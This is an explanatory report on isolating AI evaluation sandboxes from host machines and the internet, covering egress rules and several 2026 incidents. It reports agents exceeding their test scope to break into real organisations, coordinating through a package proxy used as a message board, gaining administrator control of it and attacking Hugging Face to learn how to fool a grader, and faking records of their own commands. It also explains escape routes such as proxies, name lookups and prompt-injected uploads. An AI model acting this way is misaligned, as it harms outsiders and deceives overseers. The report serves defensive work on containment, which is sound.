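# Isolating AI test systems from the internet, and who is responsible when isolation fails

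## What an evaluation sandbox is and who takes part in a test

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI model can run commands, write programs and attack practice targets without affecting anything outside. AI companies and government institutes use sandboxes for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In some of these tests, the model's task is to break into the computers of an imaginary company. Several times in 2026, a model given such a task broke into a real organisation's systems instead. How such a test works and how many organisations take part determine which safeguards should have stopped the model and who was responsible for them.

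### A test from start to finish

In these tests, the model works as an agent. It takes many steps and uses tools such as a command line or a browser, rather than giving one reply to one question as a chatbot would.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a small firm's network. The evaluator invents a shipping company, Tallow Reed, and builds two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. One is the agent's workstation, and the other is the company's file server. The server has a security weakness, and a text file somewhere on it contains a random string, called the flag. Security specialists call this kind of exercise a capture-the-flag task.

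The model runs on the developer's servers, not on either of these machines, and a separate program, the harness, passes messages between the model and the workstation. The harness first gives the model its task, which is to retrieve the flag from Tallow Reed's server. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the other machines on the network. The harness runs the command on the workstation and returns the output, and the model replies with another command. This exchange can continue for hours. When the model submits a string, the harness checks it against the real flag and records the result. This whole process is called a run. After each run, the evaluator deletes both machines and builds fresh copies for the next one.

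Much of this setup is available ready-made in Inspect, an open-source test harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, a test designer can define an agent machine and a "victim" machine, copy a flag file onto the victim, and have Inspect create a separate sandbox for each task so that tasks do not interfere with one another. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this as a security feature, since nothing happens inside unless Inspect starts it.

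The sandbox therefore confines the model's actions rather than the model itself. The effects of a command can get out, most often through a network connection from the workstation to a machine outside the sandbox. If the workstation can reach the public internet, the harness will run a command aimed at a stranger's server just as it runs one aimed at the practice server.

Now suppose that a real Tallow Reed has a website. The agent has instructions to attack Tallow Reed, and from a workstation connected to the internet it can find both the simulated target and the real one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this happening to a model from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A few days later, OpenAI (2026), maker of the GPT series, reported that one of its models had run into the same problem in a separate test.

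Larger tests can use a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines built for practising or testing attacks. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight for *AgentCyberRange*, with 156 internal machines in total. They arranged the machines in layers, so that an agent has to take over one before it can reach the next, and included services with no flaw to find. Some of the ranges also have decoy machines and working defences. They built these networks because, they argue, capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade but leave out most of what a real intruder does, such as finding a way in, gathering information and spreading from machine to machine. The best system in their June 2026 tests completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% with more concrete hints.

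The two formats often overlap. In the AISI test that went wrong in July 2026, agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, according to OpenAI, whose models took part.

More realistic simulations make it harder for a model to tell where the simulation ends. Test designers give their simulated companies plausible names, documents and settings because a model's score on an obviously fake target is a poor measure of what it could do to a real one. As Anthropic pointed out, this means a realistic-looking target is not in itself clear evidence to the model that it has left the exercise.

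### Why these tests run without the usual filters

Part of the reason the model did not refuse is that evaluators switch off some of the protections that released models have. The most important are cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these as filters that read a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking activity, such as developing malware or writing code to exploit a flaw.

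With the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model cannot carry out the attack or that it can but the filters caught it. The developer needs to know which, because it decides how strong the filters must be from what the model could do without them. OpenAI (2026) describes the goal as an estimate of "maximal cyber capabilities". AISI gives the same reason in its *Incident Report*, the August account of the July test, and adds that switching off classifiers has been common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models.

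A model keeps at least some of what it learned about safe behaviour when its classifiers are turned off. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training, and Anthropic distinguishes them from the "helpful-only" versions that it sometimes uses in testing. OpenAI's models ran with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests, and OpenAI notes that they also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that accompany its released products. Some models are tested before their training is complete, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, warns that models in development may not yet have finished safety and alignment training. The amount of restraint left in a model therefore differs from test to test, and one reason for testing is to find out how much there is, since the evaluator cannot know in advance.

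When a model is tested without the usual safeguards, the sandbox is the remaining protection. Anthropic wrote that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." The tests behind its three main incidents ran without cyber classifiers. When Anthropic later checked those incidents against the classifiers of a released model, Claude Fable 5, it found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. This was a company's check of its own product on cases it already knew about, so it shows little about how the classifiers would handle something new.

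Cyber evaluations also put more strain on isolation than most tests do. Anthropic observes that they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles. Evaluators run them many thousands of times, so rare events turn up. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six that had led to a break-in. That is about one in 23,500, so a few trial runs would be very unlikely to reveal the problem.

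Evaluators can rely less on isolation if they also monitor what the model attacks. Measuring the most a model can do requires removing filters that block hacking, but evaluators can still watch where the hacking goes. A monitor that halts a run when the agent starts attacking an outside address would not weaken a test of attacks on Tallow Reed. In July 2026, the tests that went wrong at AISI lacked such monitoring, and Anthropic conceded in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

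### Three ways for isolation to fail

The 2026 cases fall into three kinds, depending on how the agent got onto the internet. The distinction matters little to the company whose server the agent attacks, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

A sandbox escape occurs when an agent uses a flaw to get past isolation that was in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for installing software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

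Sometimes a model can reach the internet without breaking out of its sandbox because of a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open in a way its operators did not intend. Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations from test environments that Anthropic had believed to be offline. Irregular, a security testing firm, had built those environments.

An evaluator may also grant internet access on purpose, and the agent may misuse it. AISI let its agents go online to download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI, these included an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

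AISI stressed that its case was not an escape, and Anthropic contrasted the "open path" its models had used with the flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited. Both organisations are right on the facts, though they also have an obvious interest in avoiding the more alarming word. The word "escape" needs care because a sandbox has more than one boundary. In AISI's case, the virtual machines kept agents away from the institute's other systems, as intended, but AISI had chosen to open the boundary between the agents and the internet.

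The remedies differ too. Installing every available security update would not have closed a connection that was open by mistake. Quickly checking whether the workstation could load a public web page would have exposed that mistake, but it would have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's sandbox, where the way out was through a service the agents had permission to use. Neither measure helps when access is granted deliberately. Protection then has to come from limits on which destinations the agent can contact, a person or automated system monitoring the run, and a clear scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks that the test permits.

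This sorting describes what happened to the connection and does not settle how well or badly the model behaved once it was online. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents largely to the models' belief that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards the answer that let them carry on. Reaching the internet, which isolation is meant to prevent, is also a separate event from breaking into someone's system. In every one of these cases, the agent had to do something further once it was online before it caused a problem for an outsider.

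### Who takes part

The developer makes the model and decides who may test it with its filters off. AISI, for instance, can disable the filters because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner. The evaluator runs the test, and usually chooses the tasks, sets the scope and reads the results. Developers often act as their own evaluators for routine testing before a release. Outside evaluators include AISI, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the independent organisations METR and Apollo Research. AISI has helped the other three adopt the sandboxing tools it built for Inspect.

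An environment supplier builds the test environment, including its simulated company, machines and network settings. Developers buy or borrow these environments because outside suppliers together can offer more variety than one company could build alone. Anthropic gives this reason for working with partners.

Everyone else involved in a test builds on general-purpose software and cloud computers supplied by other firms. Most of these firms play no part in designing the test and may not know that it is happening. JFrog, for example, makes Artifactory, the package service at the centre of the OpenAI case, but OpenAI hosted that copy in its own research environment. Similarly, Inspect commonly uses Docker, a program that runs software in separate compartments on one machine. AISI tells users that Inspect checks whether their version of Docker has the features Inspect needs, but not whether they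 have installed Docker's security updates. Whoever runs the test is responsible for installing security updates for both Docker and the machine it runs on.

A test can also involve outsiders who never agreed to take part. Some are companies that an agent attacks directly. Others run public services that the agent uses along the way, or are people it tries to fool, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. These outsiders may not notice what the agent is doing. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had contacted by then had not detected the activity themselves.

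One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the 2026 cases divided them up quite differently:

| Role | OpenAI's internal test | Tests in Irregular's environments | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic; in separate tests, OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the models that went out of scope |
| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic with Irregular; Irregular for OpenAI | AISI |
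| Test environment | OpenAI, using JFrog's package service | Irregular | AISI |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face and users of several other online services | Owners of real websites and systems; the public registry of Python software | GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and people who use it |

The role in the middle column differs between the two accounts. Anthropic describes evaluations that Irregular built and that Anthropic runs regularly before a release, while OpenAI describes Irregular as running the tests. Irregular was therefore closer to a supplier for Anthropic and closer to an evaluator for OpenAI. Knowledge of the set-up was also divided. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the environment Irregular had built gave them access.

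## How a test system is isolated from its host machine and the network

A sandbox has one boundary with its host, the computer it runs on, and another with all outside networks. Either can be strong while the other is weak. In the AISI incident of July 2026, for example, the virtual machines stayed isolated from their host, but the internet connection was open.

### Three axes of isolation

Along with its sandboxing tools, AISI published a protocol for working out how much isolation a test needs. It classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox stops the model from breaking into the host system. The network axis covers what the model can contact, including the internet.

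Treating these three axes separately lets an evaluator focus on the ones that matter for a given test. A model that only answers written questions has no tools, so the other two axes hardly matter. If a model writes Python to solve mathematics problems, its code needs a sandbox but no network. The Tallow Reed test is harder to contain, because the agent needs a full command line and a network with something on it to attack. Taking away its tools would ruin the test, so containment depends almost entirely on the host and network boundaries.

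AISI's general rule is that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need more secure sandboxes. The toolkit is meant to support case-by-case decisions by the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, follows the same principle of "matching containment to the risk of the work".

The tooling axis is easy to neglect because some tools run outside the sandbox. Inspect's offline setting applies only to programs in the container, so a web search tool, or a test designer's code for a custom tool, can still reach the internet because it runs elsewhere. Some model providers also offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the evaluator's network rules do not apply. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

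There is little international guidance on how to isolate a test system. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document in July that refers readers to other texts for sandbox configuration. One of these is NIST AI 800-2, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026 and described its adoption as voluntary. Developers can add their own conditions, as Anthropic does for outside evaluators. But evaluators mostly have to look up exact settings in the sandboxing software's documentation.

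### What the Inspect toolkit provides

AISI's toolkit has three plugins for Inspect. The Docker Compose plugin runs several containers together and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin runs full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI's current documentation also lists sandboxes from other suppliers, including two commercial cloud services and one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* (2025) is a separate extension for cyber evaluations with agents.

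All of these connect to Inspect through the same few operations, such as running a command or reading a file. A designer can therefore move a test from containers to virtual machines without rewriting most of it, but the network protection may not carry over. METR runs its tests on Hawk, a platform built on Inspect, and METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that Hawk's guarantees apply to its Kubernetes sandboxes but not automatically to other kinds. An evaluator who changes the sandbox type has to check the isolation again.

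### Separating the sandbox from its host

The simplest arrangement has no boundary. Inspect's "local" option runs the agent's commands on the same machine as the test. It needs no setup, but it gives the agent the same access to files and passwords as the harness. AISI's *Sandboxes* recommends it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. Hawk blocks it at every isolation level.

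A container is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine, with its own files and its own view of the network. Containers use few resources, so one server can run dozens at once. But they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. If an agent takes over the kernel, it controls everything on the machine, including other people's tests.

An agent may be able to escape a badly configured container without exploiting a kernel flaw. AISI measured this with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which the flag lies outside the container. When told to try, advanced models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes, such as special privileges over the host. AISI ran the containers inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still inside a sandbox. The public tasks use known types of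 weakness, so the results are better evidence about careless configuration than about well-maintained containers.

Some dangerous mistakes are ordinary, such as letting a container write to a folder on the host so that results are easy to collect. If that folder also holds the test's configuration file, the agent could rewrite the file and give later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect now blocks such write access unless the designer explicitly allows it. AISI also tells users not to rely on giving the agent a limited user account, since a capable model may gain full control inside its container.

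gVisor is an option between a container and a virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes it as a reimplementation of the Linux kernel's interface. It runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's kernel requests itself, so an attack written for the host's real kernel meets different software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company uses gVisor when its claude.ai chatbot runs code.

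A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and needs a second flaw, in the software that divides the physical computer, to get out. According to the University of Cambridge's guidance on Docker's microVM sandboxes, an agent can start its own containers inside a sandbox, but the Docker service it uses exists only inside the virtual machine and gives it no control over the host's Docker service.

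MicroVMs have more drawbacks. METR's strictest type cannot use graphics processors (GPUs) or run 32-bit programs, and it shuts down after moving about 8 GiB of data. On half a processor, a loop that started one program after another ran at about 35 starts a second with the most restricted network setting, compared with about 410 with the most open. Most of that slowdown comes from recording every program start rather than from the virtual machine itself. Isolation also makes observation harder. When Anthropic put its Cowork product in a virtual machine, customers found that their security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

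None of Hawk's hardened options supports GPUs, so an evaluator who needs a GPU has to run that part of the test in an ordinary container. If the code is also untrusted, METR recommends compensating with measures such as closer monitoring or a machine reserved for the test.

A separate physical machine provides the strongest isolation, because an agent that takes control of the whole computer can't reach any other system unless someone has connected the machine to one. The evaluator pays for hardware that sits idle between tests, and must reset it reliably after each run. If the machine has no internet connection, someone also has to load all the software beforehand. Inspect has an option for offline machines that checks for the necessary system images at the start and stops with an error if one is missing. Evaluators can rarely disconnect the machine completely when testing someone else's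 model, because the harness has to contact the developer's servers.

### Network settings, from closed to open

Outbound access, or egress, refers to the connections a test system may open to anything outside itself. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, includes limits on egress among its mandatory controls for agents. Such limits usually start with default-deny, a rule that blocks every connection not expressly permitted. A Hawk sandbox starts with access only to its own machines and an internal name service, and the evaluator has to opt in to anything more.

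The harness can still work when the test system has no network connection, because it sends commands and files through the sandbox software's control channel. Without a connection, every run takes place under the same conditions, and the agent cannot look up answers or access outside systems. A test with several machines needs an internal network on which they can reach only each other.

Both versions depend on the offline setting being in force, which is easy to get wrong. If a designer gives Inspect no network configuration, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. If the designer supplies a configuration file, perhaps just to add a second machine, that file replaces the generated one. Docker's default then applies, which allows outbound internet access unless the designer restores the offline setting by hand.

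The next setting permits a connection to a model API, the interface through which software sends text to a model and gets its replies. An evaluator needs this connection to test a finished agent product that runs inside the sandbox and calls the model itself. Inspect's usual design does not need it, because the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. When the connection is permitted, isolation depends on the API doing nothing except returning the model's replies.

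That assumption failed in Claude Cowork, whose sandbox needed access to Anthropic's API, which also accepts file uploads. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the files through because the API was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carried the sandbox's own access token. The provider's web search creates a similar hazard in an evaluation, because the sandbox contacts only the API but the provider's servers can reach the whole web.

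A package proxy is an internal service that fetches public software packages and stores copies, so that test systems need not contact the internet. This lets the agent install tools that the designer did not think of, which matters for measuring what it can do. In late 2025, CAISI reported in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that installing packages was the most common use of internet access in its tests. But the proxy usually has internet access, so isolation depends on the agent being unable to use the proxy for anything except installing packages. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in such a proxy (GitLab, 2026), and OpenAI has since rebuilt its research environment.

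Even a proxy without flaws can allow a test result to be invalid. In a CAISI test, agents had to fix old bugs in public software, and they had internet access so that they could install what they needed. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, including through the ordinary package installer. Blocking web access while leaving the latest packages available would not have prevented o3 from using the installer this way. The proxy would also have to limit which versions an agent can get.

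Cached web pages suit tests that involve research or reading documentation. The agent sees a fixed set of pages the evaluator collected beforehand, so every model gets the same material even if the real sites change. The cache must never fetch a missing page from the live web, or it becomes another proxy with outside access. The evaluator also has to make sure the saved pages do not contain the answers.

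An allowlist is the list of destinations that a default-deny rule permits. It might include a package registry, a documentation site and a service for looking up the factors of large numbers, which CAISI saw agents use in cryptography tasks. Since late 2025, CAISI's policy has been to run coding tests fully offline and to let agents in cyber tests install packages and visit listed domains.

An allowlist is safe only if nothing an agent can do at a permitted destination will cause harm. After the Cowork problem, Anthropic concluded that it should treat each entry as a "capability grant" rather than merely an address. A code-sharing site, for example, lets people publish as well as download. Hawk's proxy therefore limits the types of request an agent can make. By default, an agent can download a project from GitHub but cannot upload changes to it. METR acknowledges that this has limits, because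 a request to read a page can still carry data in the URL, and some sites take actions in response to such requests.

Open internet access gives the most realistic conditions, and some tests require it, but it also lets agents cheat. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding a solution online, and one in which o3 did. When a sandbox has full internet access, the network boundary no longer protects outsiders, but it can still protect the evaluator's own systems. Hawk, for example, blocks even these sandboxes from reaching its internal infrastructure and other runs.

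### Name lookups and access keys

Before a program can contact a website, it must ask a name server for the site's numerical address. That server may pass the request on to others across the internet. A sandbox with no web access can therefore still send data out by including it in the name it looks up. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* notes that a filter can block a web request while the lookup still reveals the name. On its most restricted networks, METR answers lookups with placeholder addresses, and an outside proxy finds the real ones.

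A sandbox can also reveal information about its host to the system inside it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and told it to find out where it was. At first, the agent's only outside connection was through AISI's proxies for model APIs. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in the name-lookup settings, and identified AISI from its security certificates. When AISI added another proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it and contacted outside services directly. A proxy controls only the traffic that goes through it, so a separate rule has to block every other route.

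In the same experiment, a single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had customised, and the agent used the names to reconstruct a history of the institute's research. Narrower permissions could have limited the request to the one model the agent needed.

Sharing an access key between runs creates a related problem, because any restriction on the key applies to all of them. On Hawk, every task in a batch uses one token for its requests to models, so an evaluator who wants to allow the provider's web search for one task and forbid it for another has to put them in separate batches. A stolen shared key also exposes every run that uses it, and cancelling the key interrupts them all. Giving runs separate identities avoids these problems. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates a network rule that lets one sandbox download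 from GitHub and blocks another that has a different identity.

Keys are safest outside the sandbox, whatever their permissions, because an agent cannot copy or send a key it never has. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped this, since the request appeared to come from a legitimate user.

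Hawk keeps the keys for model providers away from the agent by having the harness make the model calls. For other services, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to a permitted request. The agent can still use the access the key provides, but only through requests the proxy allows and only during the run. However, some websites repeat a request's contents in their reply, which could expose the key to the agent, so METR tells evaluators to specify exactly which pages may receive it.

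### A worked example

Suppose the Tallow Reed test now has three machines: the agent's workstation, a company web server and the file server that holds the flag. The agent has to take over the web server before it can reach the file server. It also needs software packages for a network scanner and a database client. The model runs on its developer's servers, behind an API.

The designer can put the workstation and the web server on one internal network, and the web server and the file server on another. Only the web server is on both. A default-deny rule blocks everything except these connections:

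| From | To | Purpose | If packages are installed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model API | Send messages to the model; the harness holds the key | Unchanged |
| Harness | All three machines | Run commands and copy files through the control channel | Unchanged |
| Workstation | Web server | Attack the first target | Unchanged |
| Web server | File server | Reach the second target after taking over the first | Unchanged |
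| Workstation | Package proxy | Download the two packages | Removed |
| Package proxy | Public package registry | Fetch packages that the proxy has not stored | Removed |

The connection in the last row is the easiest to forget because it starts outside the sandbox, and a review of the three machines' settings would not show it. Together, the connections in the last two rows form an indirect path to the internet through a permitted service that has its own outside access.

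On Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes, the ordinary setting for internet access applies to the whole sandbox. If the designer opened the internet to the workstation to get two packages, Tallow Reed's servers would get access too, unless the designer cut them off from every network, which would make them useless as targets. Hawk therefore rejects a configuration that opens the internet for one machine while another is only on an internal network.

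Installing the packages in advance removes the last two rows. The designer downloads both packages on a separate machine before any agent is involved, saves them in the workstation's disk image and starts each run from a copy of that image. The only connection that leaves the test environment is then the harness's connection to the model API, which the agent cannot use directly. The designer still has to keep the provider's web search switched off.

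This restricts the agent. If it would have succeeded with a third package, the test will understate its ability. CAISI allowed installations in cyber tests to avoid this sort of error. An evaluator can reduce the problem by including many common tools. For two known packages, a live connection is probably not worth the risk.

### When a second control helps

Engineers often add a second control in case the first one fails. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together. The chance of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*:

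P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed)

Suppose two controls each fail in one run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together in one run in a million. If half of the first control's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both fail in about one run in 2,000. Over the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, there would probably be no joint failures in the first case and about 70 in the second. Real failures don't occur at a fixed rate per run, since a wrong setting affects every run that uses it, but a shared cause still makes joint failures more likely.

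If two network filters run inside the same virtual machine, an agent with full control of the machine can turn both off. The original Cowork design had six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic counts only two that would still work after such a takeover, because they operate outside the virtual machine's kernel. In METR's most restricted setting, the virtual machine has no network card and a proxy outside the machine filters its traffic, so taking full control of the machine does not let the agent reach anything more.

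Two controls can also seem to back each other up when they do not protect the same route. For example, a default-deny rule around a sandbox may permit traffic to a package proxy. If an agent takes over the proxy, the rule will not stop it from reaching the internet that way. A firewall on another machine that let the proxy contact only the package registry would be a second control on that route.

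How reliable a control is also depends on who built it. Anthropic found that established components such as gVisor had been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed in Cowork was a proxy it had built itself. If one team writes two filters based on the same mistaken assumption about what an approved destination can do, both will let the same traffic through.

For high-risk runs, METR recommends adding a person who approves the agent's actions as they happen. This control is fairly independent of the others because it still works when a network setting is wrong. However, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

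## When a permitted service becomes a route to the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI's test environment successfully blocked agents from connecting directly to the internet. The agents instead reached it through a package proxy they had permission to use, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed agents misusing the same proxy three times since May.

### The intended design

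OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python and other tools. It set the network rules separately, depending on the work. Some runs had no outside access, some could install software packages, and some could read websites through a service called WebCache.

OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory as a package proxy. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but Artifactory could, so they had the same indirect path as in the Tallow Reed example. That example involved one workstation, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents.

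Artifactory also connected the agents to one another. OpenAI meant most of them to work alone, and the containers kept their files and programs separate. But large numbers of runs shared one copy of Artifactory, and many used the same login credential. Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see which packages the others were fetching (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

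The evaluation behind the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. The instructions allow the agent to exploit only that weakness. Agents instead used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it contact outside websites for them and to take control of it.

### Warnings from May to July

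The first warnings came from training, which used the same research environment. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but saved a file there while trying. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed. More agents found these notes and added their own, until Artifactory became a message board. They did this with the credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

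Agents first got internet access through Artifactory on 26 May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. The leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training models in this environment. One internal research model began training on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI trained this model to be especially persistent, and it could read the messages that earlier models had left. It later led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during part of the model's training, and some earned a reward. Leaving the route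 open in May therefore exposed outsiders for a few extra weeks and probably also helped teach the next model to look for such routes.

On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. On-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. Agents kept control of Artifactory for another eight days.

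On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI took this copy of Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a new copy. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, limited the requests that agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

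These repairs fixed the flaw that responders had found, but the design still let agents share a service with its own internet connection.

### From the restart to Hugging Face

The earliest of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Three hours later, an agent reached an outside website. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

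On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory, and the filter did not stop it.

Once online, agents took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They used it as a base because it gave them a freer connection than Artifactory. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used the credentials together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

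Agents ran commands in 41 of Hugging Face's processes for handling datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also changed code in a private repository, but it never reached a live product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company confirmed that the software it distributes was clean. The damage was therefore mostly to confidentiality, though the company also had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

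OpenAI found no other break-in on this scale. But during the same incident, agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

### How OpenAI discovered its part

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It had worked out that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not whose, and it reported the attack to the police. To reconstruct what had happened, it needed a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off this kind of filter for the attacking agents. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

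On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then, agents had been attacking OpenAI's own research systems for several days. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents gained control of one of the underlying servers and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect customer data.

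While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in to its systems. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved, and disclosed this publicly the next day.

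OpenAI took nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers to connect the attack to its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the company's monitoring as inadequate. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI refined the system knowing about this incident, so the estimate is better evidence that it would catch a similar incident than that it would catch a new kind of failure.

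### How many agents took part, and why

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company's offices. They worked from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

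They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Some agents handed out assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but might help the group.

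Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. By their account, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check *how* they had got each flag. OpenAI had first said, on 21 July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

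OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's August summary also describes the worry about the scorer, but still lists looking up solutions as a main cause. The METR account fits the records better because it explains why agents kept going after they had the flags. This also limits what an evaluator can achieve by keeping the answers secret, since an agent that already has an answer may still try to leave the sandbox to find out how the test is graded.

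Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack anyway, reasoning that it would help the group.

Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were all small tests, apparently intended to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but an evaluator cannot safely rely on a record that an agent can change.

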